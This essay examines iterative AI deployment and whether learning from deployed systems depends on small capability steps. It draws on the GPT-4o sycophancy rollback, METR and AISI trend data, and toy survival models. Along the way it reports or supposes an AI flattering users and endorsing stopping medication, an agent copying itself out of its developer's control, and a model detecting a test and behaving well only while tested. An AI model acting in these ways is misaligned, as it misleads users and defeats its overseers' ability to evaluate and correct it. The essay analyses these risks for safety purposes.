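# Learning from deployed AI systems and its dependence on gradual capability gains

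## The argument for learning by deploying

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and other AI developers learn about many of their systems' faults only once people are using them. Under a policy of iterative deployment, a developer releases AI systems in succession and uses what it observes in use to make the next one safer. Defenders of the policy offer it as part of the answer to misalignment, which OpenAI defines as behaviour out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. Examples include a chatbot that flatters people against its maker's guidelines and a software agent that works to escape human control. The rival approach would be to establish from theory or laboratory work that a system is safe before anyone relies on it, but advocates of iterative deployment doubt that anybody can do this well enough.

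Here, a "generation" is one of a developer's successive deployed systems, whether the public can use it or only the developer's staff can. A "step" is the difference in capability between one generation and the next. Much of the dispute over iterative deployment is about how large the steps can be before learning from deployment stops working.

### The loop

One pass of the process has five stages.

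1. The developer deploys a system, to everyone, to a limited group or only inside the company.
2. Users, staff and monitoring software observe how it behaves, including behaviour that no test had looked for.
3. The developer diagnoses the failure by finding what in the training, the instructions or the surrounding software produced it.
4. The developer corrects the failure, by retraining the system or putting a safeguard around it, and tests the correction.
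5. The developer carries the lesson over to the next generation, as a new test, a different training method or a stricter rule for release.

The correction cycle is the time from when a failure occurs to when a tested fix is in place, so it covers stages two to four. Carry-over is the degree to which a fix or lesson from one generation still holds for the next. Without carry-over, iterative deployment is ordinary product maintenance, because each system improves while in service but its successor starts from nothing. The safety argument is about systems that do not exist yet, so it depends heavily on the fifth stage.

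Developers can learn from deployment without releasing a model to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes doing so with a model that only the company's own staff could use. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures it had observed into new tests, and then restored access. The outline of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) shows that the company now plans separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

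A second loop runs through society. People use a system and learn what it does well and where it fails, schools, firms and courts adapt, and legislators write rules. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives "people, policymakers, and institutions" time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes are still fairly low. Three years later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put more weight on this loop. In *Our principles* (2026), he wrote that society has to contend with each successive level of AI capability, and that this takes time. His examples were defences that no developer can build into a model alone, such as protecting against new pathogens and using AI to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit them. He added that iterative deployment was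 not meant as OpenAI's only safety strategy and that technical work on alignment had to continue.

Developers can respond to problems with a deployed model much faster than legislatures can. A company can withdraw a model in a day or two, but a legislature that starts work on a model's effects may not finish until several newer generations have appeared. Progress slow enough for developers to correct their systems could therefore still be far too fast for legislatures.

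### Why continuity matters to the argument

OpenAI gives the fullest statement of the reasoning in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company loosely describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wrote that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems.

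OpenAI argued that the right safety practice depends on whether AI capabilities advance suddenly or gradually. In what it called a discontinuous world, developers can only practice for the arrival of AGI, by treating today's systems with far more caution than their apparent power would justify. In a continuous world, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Deployment then "aids rather than opposes safety", and a company that holds a system back loses information it will need later.

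Learning from deployment depends on gradual capability gains because lessons from one system apply to the next only to the extent that both fail for the same reasons. If the next system is slightly more capable, most of its faults will probably be the same as or similar to earlier ones, and tests built on past failures will have a fair chance of catching them. If it is much more capable, it may be able to do things its predecessor could not, and developers will have no past failures at those things to learn from. OpenAI stated this dependence explicitly, and elsewhere in the same document it called the steady growth in usefulness over the years "an advantage for safety", since the world could encounter better capabilities in increments.

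The company cautioned, however, that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, it said, it might restrict the model to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed without releasing the AI itself. The company thereby conceded that lessons can fail to carry over even when models have become steadily more useful.

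OpenAI gave little evidence that progress will stay continuous, beyond the fact that it has looked steady so far. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz called continuity the one core assumption that OpenAI had made explicit, and he thought it far too strong. He considered GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 plausible cases of discontinuous progress. He granted that nobody should expect an instant leap from useless to self-improving AI, but he worried about a change between models after which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He still supported iterative deployment for present systems, provided that developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". Some of this disagreement arises because "gradual" has several meanings.

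The 2023 document instead treats deployment as a way of *making* the transition gradual. In it, OpenAI wanted to deploy "less powerful versions of the technology" to minimise situations in which humanity has one shot to get things right. A developer that releases every intermediate version exposes the world to several small steps, while one that saves up two years of progress exposes it to one large step, even if their research advances at the same rate. Developers can therefore partly choose the size of the steps, though how much control they have is less clear. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told the reporter Nolan (2025) that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI could always work like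 this, since some of its systems might differ significantly from anything it had deployed before.

In the 2023 document, OpenAI also said that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment "could shift" at some point, and that it would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. Its examples of downsides were empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race. It gave no threshold or test for recognising the shift. It also predicted that an AGI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that started slowly would probably be fast in its final stages. It thought a slower transition would be easier to make safe, and expected that AGI developers would need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures. OpenAI thus recommended gradual adjustment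 but expected the gradual period to end when the systems were strongest.

### Brundage's objection

OpenAI's example of the older, discontinuous way of thinking was GPT-2, a language model whose full version it held back in 2019 out of concern about malicious use. Miles Brundage, who had led the company's policy research and took part in discussions about the release, objected to this account. According to Nolan, he called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step. Brundage also said that none of the caution had rested on a belief in discontinuous AGI.

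The documents from 2019 largely support his account. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The smallest, with 124 million, came out in February, followed by 355 million in May and 774 million in August. With the August release, OpenAI announced partnerships with four research organisations and said that their findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could change its plan to publish the largest model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the technical report that accompanied the August release, was revised in November, the same month the 1.5-billion-parameter version came out.

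Before that last release, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small increase between the two largest models made it more inclined to publish. However, a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremist groups could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company considered too low for use on its own. OpenAI went ahead with the release, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had thus treated a small measured increase between models as a reason to release six years before it set out its contrast between two worlds.

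GPT-2's release differed from the later practice in that its stages were sizes of a single model family. OpenAI had already announced the largest when it released the smallest, so the staging controlled who had access to a capability that already existed. Each release was also irreversible, because OpenAI published the weights (the trained parameters) and anyone who had downloaded a version could keep it. The company could withhold only the larger versions it had not yet released. thezvi distinguishes between open and closed deployment, arguing that a developer that keeps the model on its own machines can be bolder because it has better options if something goes wrong.

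If Brundage is right, there is a third option besides practising for a sudden AGI and learning from continuous progress. A developer that does not know whether its next capability gain will be large can release the system in stages, measure what happens and hold the rest back until the results are in. Brundage feared that OpenAI's account of the GPT-2 release would shift the burden of proof, so that the company would keep shipping unless those urging caution had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. In 2026 Altman moved partway towards Brundage's view. He still called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but he credited it with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

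### An ordinary success: the GPT-4o rollback

A small case shows the loop most clearly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage such behaviour, so this was misalignment by the company's own definition, though mild.

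OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's fuller account of the GPT‑4o update. The update combined several changes, meant among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning is the training stage in which a model produces answers and adjusts towards those that score well, and several such signals together determine the score. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

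Before release, the model generally did well on automated evaluations, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were not looking for sycophancy, and no evaluation required for launch measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the good evaluation and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was itself a small deployment, and its results were misleading. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which measure the kind of approval that the update had trained the model to win. Observing a model in use is little help when the measure has the same flaw as the training.

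The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the weekend OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night staff reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and completed the reversal five days after the rollout began.

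Users supplied much of the evidence. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected users' reports, including cases where ChatGPT had praised an absurd business idea and endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a rare kind of bad answer would soon reach someone who would complain about it.

The fault was easy to correct, partly because it was visible in the model's plain-text output. OpenAI ran the model on its own systems and still had the earlier version, so it could withdraw the faulty one from all users without first understanding what had gone wrong in training. The model also did nothing to prevent its own replacement. Withdrawing it could not restore the time lost by people who had acted on bad advice, but the damage did not reduce anyone's ability to stop it.

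The correction continued after the rollback. On 2 May OpenAI was still working out the causes. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even where the evidence was a tester's impression. These lessons apply to later generations of models, and they were the most valuable result of the episode if OpenAI followed them. Outsiders had trouble telling whether it did. In July the former officials at Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Their brief is also an example of society's loop, because people outside the company examined the failure and asked questions that OpenAI's own account had left open.

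The April update was a very small step in capability, one of a series of adjustments to the personality and helpfulness of a model almost a year old. It still produced behaviour that OpenAI had not foreseen, and the company concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Small steps evidently do not prevent failures, and at best they keep failures repairable.

The most extreme case is a system with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability of one or more AI systems to disempower humanity if they tried. If such a system failed by using that ability, there would be no earlier version to restore and perhaps nobody able to restore it. Developers hope to learn from all the generations between a flattering chatbot and that case, but this may work only if the steps between generations are small.

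## What "gradual" can mean

People who disagree about whether AI progress is gradual are often making different claims. They may mean any of the following:

- Capability rises smoothly with the computing power, data and research effort that go into it, whatever its speed in calendar time. This is input continuity.
- New systems turn out about as capable as the past trend would have led one to expect.
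- AI takes years or decades to grow from a minor influence on the world into a dominant one.
- Each generation is only slightly stronger than the one before it.
- Danger grows in step with capability, with no threshold at which a little more capability makes a system far more dangerous.

Progress can be gradual by one of these standards and abrupt by another, so evidence that capability follows a smooth curve may be weak evidence that learning from deployment will work.

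### Smoothness relative to inputs

Google DeepMind bases its safety planning on input continuity, the assumption that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. The assumption does not cover how fast capabilities will rise in calendar time. Samuel Albanie, who co-wrote the company's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, discussed it with the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*.

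If capability increases predictably with inputs, DeepMind can estimate what its next systems will be able to do and build defences against those abilities rather than against arbitrarily powerful AI. The less predictable the gains are, the wider its safety margins have to be.

DeepMind accepts that some capability gains will be sudden, within three limits. A sudden gain must not take a model from completely incapable of a task to reliably capable of it in one jump. Such gains must be rare enough for the company to deal with each one at reasonable expense. They must also be confined to a narrow skill, because a model that leaps ahead at one thing will probably still be too weak at others to do much with it.

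In a footnote, DeepMind adds that a drastic enough acceleration would also count as a jump, but only if capability accelerates relative to the inputs. Suppose AI systems take over a company's research and do ten years' worth of it in one year. Capability would rise sharply that year, but so would research effort, so input continuity would still hold. DeepMind accepts that automated research may well produce a large jump of this kind in calendar time.

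Filan asked how anyone could work iteratively under those conditions, since people need time to run experiments, think about the results and build fixes. Albanie replied that the company would measure its models' research abilities carefully, repeat its safety checks at shorter and shorter intervals, and stop if the checks could not keep up. Filan imagined the checkpoints arriving every three days and then every day and a half, which would be too fast for human staff. Albanie agreed that AI systems would have to do much of the safety work at that pace. He thought the difficulty of setting this up with enough confidence was one of the most likely reasons for a pause. Input continuity therefore helps a developer decide how much further it can go before checking again, but it doesn't guarantee that people will have time to act on what they find.

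### Agreement with the past trend

The research project AI Impacts uses a different definition, under which progress is continuous if a new observation fits the trend that one would have extrapolated from earlier data. *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* quotes this definition. The response comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants companies to stop racing to build superintelligence.

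Forecasters usually plot such trends against the date, so a system can break the trend without breaking input continuity. If a developer suddenly spends ten times as much on training and gets the improvement that ten times the computing power normally produces, its model will be far above the trend by date but on trend relative to inputs. Conversely, a new training method might make up for a shortage of chips, so that progress stays on trend by date even though capability has jumped relative to inputs.

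Whether a system is on trend also depends on what one measures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tracks them with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its models followed a straight line until Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* puts Mythos about 8 points above the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken roughly six months. Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.9 to 4.3 times, depending on which release it took as the turning point. But in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed to a graph on which Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the index itself, which he considered a broader measure than software tasks.

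Another common measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures software tasks by how long a human expert would need to do them, and estimates the task length at which a model should succeed with a given reliability. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% reliability, but on or slightly below it at 80%.

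More recent evidence suggests that Anthropic has left its old trend. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. If AI's work counts as research effort, input continuity could still hold even though the trend broke. This is difficult for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

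### Slowness in calendar time

In everyday speech, "gradual" often just means slow. Writers on AI use "takeoff" for AI's change from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. AI Impacts records the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Even a slow takeoff by this test would therefore be much faster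 than any growth the world economy has ever had.

Christiano's test measures the effects of AI, not its abilities. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes takeoff speed in capabilities from takeoff speed in impact, and the two could differ considerably. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves over many years but makes up too small a part of the economy to affect total output until it is almost transformative. That world could still fail his test, even though technical progress had been slow.

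Progress without jumps can also be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. A developer that released a model every quarter would release twelve models in those first three years.

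### The size of a step

How much stronger each generation is depends on how fast capability grows and on how long the developer waits between releases. If capability doubles at a steady rate, then:

step = 2^(time between releases / doubling time)

Estimates of the doubling time have become shorter. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the length of task that models complete half the time doubled every 196.5 days over the whole series and every 130.8 days since 2023. Anthropic's figure is roughly four months, down from seven, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated 4.2 months from METR's data since late 2024, at 80% reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also gives the institute's own February 2026 estimate for cyber tasks, 4.7 months.

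With doubling times of seven and four months, the formula gives these steps:

| Time between releases | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.1x | 1.2x |
| Three months | 1.3x | 1.7x |
| Six months | 1.8x | 2.8x |
| One year | 3.3x | 8x |

Two developers can make progress at the same rate but release models in steps of different sizes. Suppose the length of tasks their systems can handle doubles every four months, so that after a year both have a system that can handle tasks eight times as long. A developer that releases a model every quarter gets there in four steps of about 1.7x and can correct its models after each one, while a developer that releases once a year takes a single step of 8x. Their progress is equally smooth, predictable and fast in calendar time.

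By the same formula, a developer must release at least once per doubling time to limit each step to a doubling. If AI-driven acceleration cut the doubling time to two months, quarterly releases would produce steps of 2.8x, the same as half-yearly releases with a four-month doubling time.

These figures are less exact than they look. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. If the doubling time were four months, the estimate would have grown by a factor of only 1.4. But Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell whether the extra gain was real.

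Task length is also only one measure of capability. METR's tasks are software tasks with clear criteria for success, and most jobs are messier. Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's internal data, that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models could complete at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If he is right, the steps in practical research ability have been smaller than the table suggests. Steps in some other abilities may still have been large, and a model that can work on tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

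### Danger without a threshold

Small gains in a system's capability can greatly increase the danger it poses, because many harmful acts succeed only if every part of them succeeds. One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps. Suppose for illustration that a model has the same chance of getting through each step and that one failure ends the attack. At 90% per step it would complete the attack about 3% of the time, and at 98% per step about 52% of the time. An improvement of less than a tenth in its reliability at each step would make complete success about fifteen times as likely. A real attacker can often retry a failed step, so the actual relationship between reliability at each step and overall success would be different.

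DeepMind expects the harms it worries about most to require complex plans. A model that has improved only moderately will usually fail at some step of such a plan, which helps the developer early on. Once a model is fairly reliable, though, small improvements can make long plans succeed quite suddenly.

OpenAI hopes that more capable AI will help solve the alignment problem. The MIRI author points out that nobody knows how capable AI would have to be to do that, how capable it would have to be to cause a global catastrophe, or whether these levels are meaningfully different. A developer moving in small steps would overshoot a dangerous threshold by less than one moving in large steps, but could still cross it without noticing. If people could not correct the first failure after that, the small step would be little help.

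### What OpenAI means by "continuous"

The MIRI author accuses OpenAI of using "continuous" to make AI development sound slow and manageable. OpenAI treats continuity as a reason for optimism about learning by trial and error, but the author objects that a predictable path can still lead to disaster. The author therefore suspects that OpenAI has confused "continuous" with "slow and gradual". Even that reading would conflict with OpenAI's forecast that the world after AGI will probably differ more from today's world than today's does from that of the 1500s. The author calls it "doublespeak" to describe a transition as gradual while also saying it will transform the whole world in a few years.

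The charge of contradiction is overstated. OpenAI wrote that it expects the transformative impact of AGI "to start within a few years", but it gave no date by which the full change it described would be complete. The MIRI author first reports this correctly, but then treats it as a prediction that centuries of change will happen in a few years. OpenAI's description of the first AGI as one point in a series of systems is mainly a claim that the steps between systems will be small, which could be true at almost any speed of progress.

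OpenAI says that iterative deployment gives society time to adapt, but small steps don't provide this time if they follow each other every few weeks. Progress would also have to be slow enough in calendar time, which OpenAI does not try to show. In 2023, it predicted that the final stages of the transition would probably be fast.

### Small steps that the public does not see

The same progress can be more gradual for a developer than for the public. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had three unreleased models, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If Anthropic released only the last of the three models, the public would get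 all at once the gains that its researchers had seen in several smaller steps.

Outsiders may also misjudge the overall rate of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been one step up at Mythos and no other change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule out that interpretation, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outside observers and policymakers have difficulty getting a strong sense of the rate of research because most of it happens inside the leading AI companies.

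Internal use lets a developer find and correct some failures, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. But a company's staff are a small and unusual group of users, and they might never see a fault that appears in one conversation in a million. Legislators, schools and other firms also can't adapt to a model they don't know about.

### A leap in one skill

Progress can also be gradual overall and abrupt in a single area. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Its test set included only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Yet on the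 graph Marcus cited, Mythos Preview was close to the trend in general capability.

DeepMind would tolerate a leap like this if weaknesses in the model's other skills limited the harm. AISI's simulated networks partly test this, because attacking them requires sustained planning as well as knowledge of particular vulnerabilities. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a second network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Its other skills were evidently good enough for these attacks. However, the networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so the results don't show that it could do the same to a well-protected company.

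Mythos Preview improved between its two versions, which further complicates measuring steps. AISI noted that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new release. A developer that tests for dangerous skills only when it launches a model under a new name could miss a step between launches.

### The meaning that learning from deployment depends on

Learning from deployment depends most directly on small steps between generations, because lessons from one system carry over less well the more the next one differs, whether or not forecasters predicted the change. Input continuity and a steady trend let the developer estimate the size of a step before taking it and divide it into smaller ones if necessary. The developer also needs enough calendar time between steps to complete a correction cycle, and society needs considerably more.

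The capability gain that matters for a given safeguard is the gain in the skill it has to contain. A company deciding whether last year's protections against hacking are still adequate needs to know how much hacking ability has increased since it last tested them. A modest rise in an index that averages many skills could conceal a large increase in that one.

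## Where the argument needs small steps

For a developer to make its next system safe by learning from the current one, five things have to be true:

1. People survive each failure and can still correct the system afterwards.
2. Somebody notices the failure.
3. The developer fixes it before the next generation arrives.
4. The fix carries over to that generation.
5. The people in charge act on what they have learned.

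If any of these premises is false, the next system may fail in the same way or worse. Some of the premises depend heavily on small steps, while others hardly depend on them at all.

### The five premises

Survival depends most directly on step size. Suppose a software agent tries to copy itself to a server outside its developer's control. If it is only slightly more capable than a predecessor that could not have come close to succeeding, it will probably get partway and leave traces, and the developer will learn that its systems try to escape. If it is far more capable, its first attempt may succeed. Survival requires small steps unless the developer has another protection, such as containment that would hold even a much stronger system.

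Small steps help people notice a failure only when the fault is visible, because users can then compare the new model with the old one. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives leaded petrol as an example of a fault that is hard to see. Lead made engines run more smoothly, but its damage was so slow and subtle that only a large test lasting decades would have revealed it. If oil companies had raised the lead content in tiny increments, nobody would have noticed the harm any sooner.

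A developer has until the next generation to fix a failure, and small steps can shorten that time. A developer that releases a model every month takes smaller steps than one that releases every quarter, but if it needs six weeks to correct a failure, the next model will arrive before the fix. Small steps do make diagnosis easier, because the developer has fewer changes to search through. They therefore help with repair, provided that the developer waits for each fix before taking the next step.

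A fix for one model carries over to the next only if the step between them is small, at least in whatever respect the fix depends on. A test for flattery that works on one chatbot will probably work on a slightly more capable successor, but a much more capable one might detect the test and avoid flattery only while taking it. A small gain in capability isn't always enough, because a developer can change its training method between two models of similar ability, and a fix that worked with the old method may not work with the new one.

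Step size is irrelevant to whether the people in charge act on what they learn. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, a very small step in capability, despite some testers' doubts. A long series of small steps could even make inaction easier, since no single step looks like a good reason to stop.

### A toy model of step size

The simple model below uses made-up numbers to illustrate when small steps improve the odds of survival.

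Suppose that capability has to rise by D units in total and that developers raise it in steps of size g, so that they need D/g steps. Let p(g) be the chance that a step of size g causes an unrecoverable failure, and suppose that the outcome of each step is independent of the others. The chance of surviving them all is:

survival = (1 − p(g))^(D/g)

With D = 10, developers could take ten steps of 1, two steps of 5 or a single step of 10. Which option is safest depends on how fast the risk grows with step size.

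| Chance of unrecoverable failure at each step | Ten steps of 1 | Two steps of 5 | One step of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.05g | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| p = 0.01g² | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0 |
| p = 0.05, whatever the size | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

When risk is proportional to the step (p = 0.05g), step size hardly matters. This would be the case if deadly thresholds were scattered along the range of capability and people had no warning of any of them, so developers would cross the same thresholds whether they took ten steps or one. However small the steps, the probability of survival stays below about 0.61.

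Small steps greatly reduce the total risk if the risk of disaster at each step, p, grows with the square of the step's size, g. With p = 0.01g², ten steps of size 1 give about a 90% chance of survival, while a single step of size 10 makes disaster certain. Risk might grow this steeply if safeguards have a margin of safety. A safeguard usually works somewhat beyond the level at which its makers tested it, so a small step stays within the margin and a large one goes well past it.

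If every release carries the same risk regardless of its size, taking smaller steps increases the total risk. Each release is another chance for someone to misconfigure a safeguard or for a training run to go wrong in a new way, and a developer that takes ten steps runs that risk ten times. The GPT-4o update was a small step and still went wrong, which suggests that part of the risk doesn't depend on the size of the step.

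More generally, if p is small, the probability of survival is roughly e^(−D × p(g)/g), so for a given D it depends on p(g)/g, the risk per unit of capability gained. Smaller steps reduce this ratio only if risk rises more than proportionally with step size. Defenders of iterative deployment who rely on small steps need this to be true, but nobody has measured whether it is.

Real risk probably has a fixed part and a part that grows with the size of the step. If a step of size g carried a risk of 0.05 plus 0.01g², the chance of survival would be 0.54 with ten steps of 1, 0.62 with five steps of 2 and 0.49 with two steps of 5. The safest step in this example is about 2, so a developer could raise the total risk by releasing either too often or too rarely. Preparing each release more carefully could lower the fixed part of the risk, which would make smaller steps worthwhile.

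### When every generation has the same flaw

The formula treats the risk at each step as independent, but the risks are related because a developer usually reuses much of its training method, data and testing methods from one generation to the next. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all the generations share a flaw that will become fatal somewhere along the ten units, however developers divide them into steps. This multiplies every figure in the table by 0.7. The best result for small steps falls from 0.90 to 0.63, and no step size can raise survival above 0.70.

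A shared flaw can also make frequent releases less dangerous than the formula implies. With a fixed 5% risk per release, ten releases are much riskier than one only because each adds a separate chance of disaster. If the 5% is the chance that a single flaw is present in every release, the chance of survival is 0.95 whether the developer makes one release or ten.

Small steps help against a flaw shared across generations if it causes mild failures before a fatal one. Developers then get several warnings, and a fix that works on one generation has a good chance of working on the rest, since they are similar enough to share the flaw. If the flaw causes no visible trouble until it is fatal, ten uneventful releases are no evidence that it is absent, and they may do harm by reassuring people.

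### Problems that nobody would find

Wentworth thinks the most important flaws in AI systems will be ones nobody sees. He begins *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* by granting that trial and error works well in most technical fields. If it also works for alignment, he argues, humanity will probably survive, so people who want to reduce extinction risk should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't work. It was already well known that trial and error could fail if capability surged so suddenly that the first powerful system had to be right on the first try, or if an AI behaved well to deceive people. Wentworth adds several causes of failure that require neither a surge nor a scheming AI.

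One of Wentworth's points is that people can train a system in a way that hides its problems. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard looks better, but customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth believes that training AI on human ratings has the same effect. It removes some real faults, but it also rewards any fault that the raters systematically overlook, and this can happen even with quite weak systems. The GPT-4o episode supports him only in part, because the wider public noticed within days the flattery that the user trial had missed.

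People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator to power a house. The generator works as promised and the plans spread around the world, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing how well it generates power would not reveal this danger. An AI could volunteer a warning, but people may not know enough to check it. If one adviser told a medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder that a certain powder would explode, and another told him that it gave visions of distant places, he could not easily tell which to believe.

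Finally, trial and error needs a measure of success. In an example Wentworth borrows from Christiano, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many forms of persuasion and see which work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants has no such quick result to learn from. If they use Bob's satisfaction as the measure, they will end up learning to persuade him.

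Small steps do not remove any of these difficulties, but the essay does not estimate how common they are. Wentworth deliberately looks for cases where trial and error fails, so the number of examples he finds is weak evidence of how often it would fail in AI.

### The air conditioner

In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Wentworth used the argument to challenge the hope that gradual progress would make alignment easier. His example was the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon, a portable single-hose unit with an average of 4.7 stars out of five. The unit took in air from the room, cooled some of it and blew the rest out of the window as hot air, so outdoor air leaked into the house to replace it. A two-hose unit avoids this by drawing in outdoor air, heating it and blowing it back out without mixing it with the air in the room. None of the reviews Wentworth saw mentioned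 the problem.

Wentworth concluded that companies fix only the problems their customers notice, and that waiting does not help because customers who miss a fault at first still miss it years later. Regulators, too, can act only on problems they notice. He expects the same with AI. In his view, the faults people can see are the easy part of alignment and will probably get fixed however fast takeoff is, while a slow takeoff does nothing for the faults they can't see.

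Wentworth rejects the objection that a disastrous fault would be obvious, arguing that hidden problems in existing industries have stayed tolerable only because those industries are not very powerful. An AI that was far better at making things look good could produce a world that only looked wonderful.

The example itself was disputed. Christiano agreed that people might paper over alignment problems even with a long time to work on them, but he estimated that using a single hose reduced efficiency by only 25–30%, which many buyers might accept for the convenience. Wentworth then tested his own machine with and without an improvised second hose and published the results in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*. He had predicted that the second hose would increase the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature by at least 50%. It increased the difference by 10% with the fan on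 low and 19% with the fan on high.

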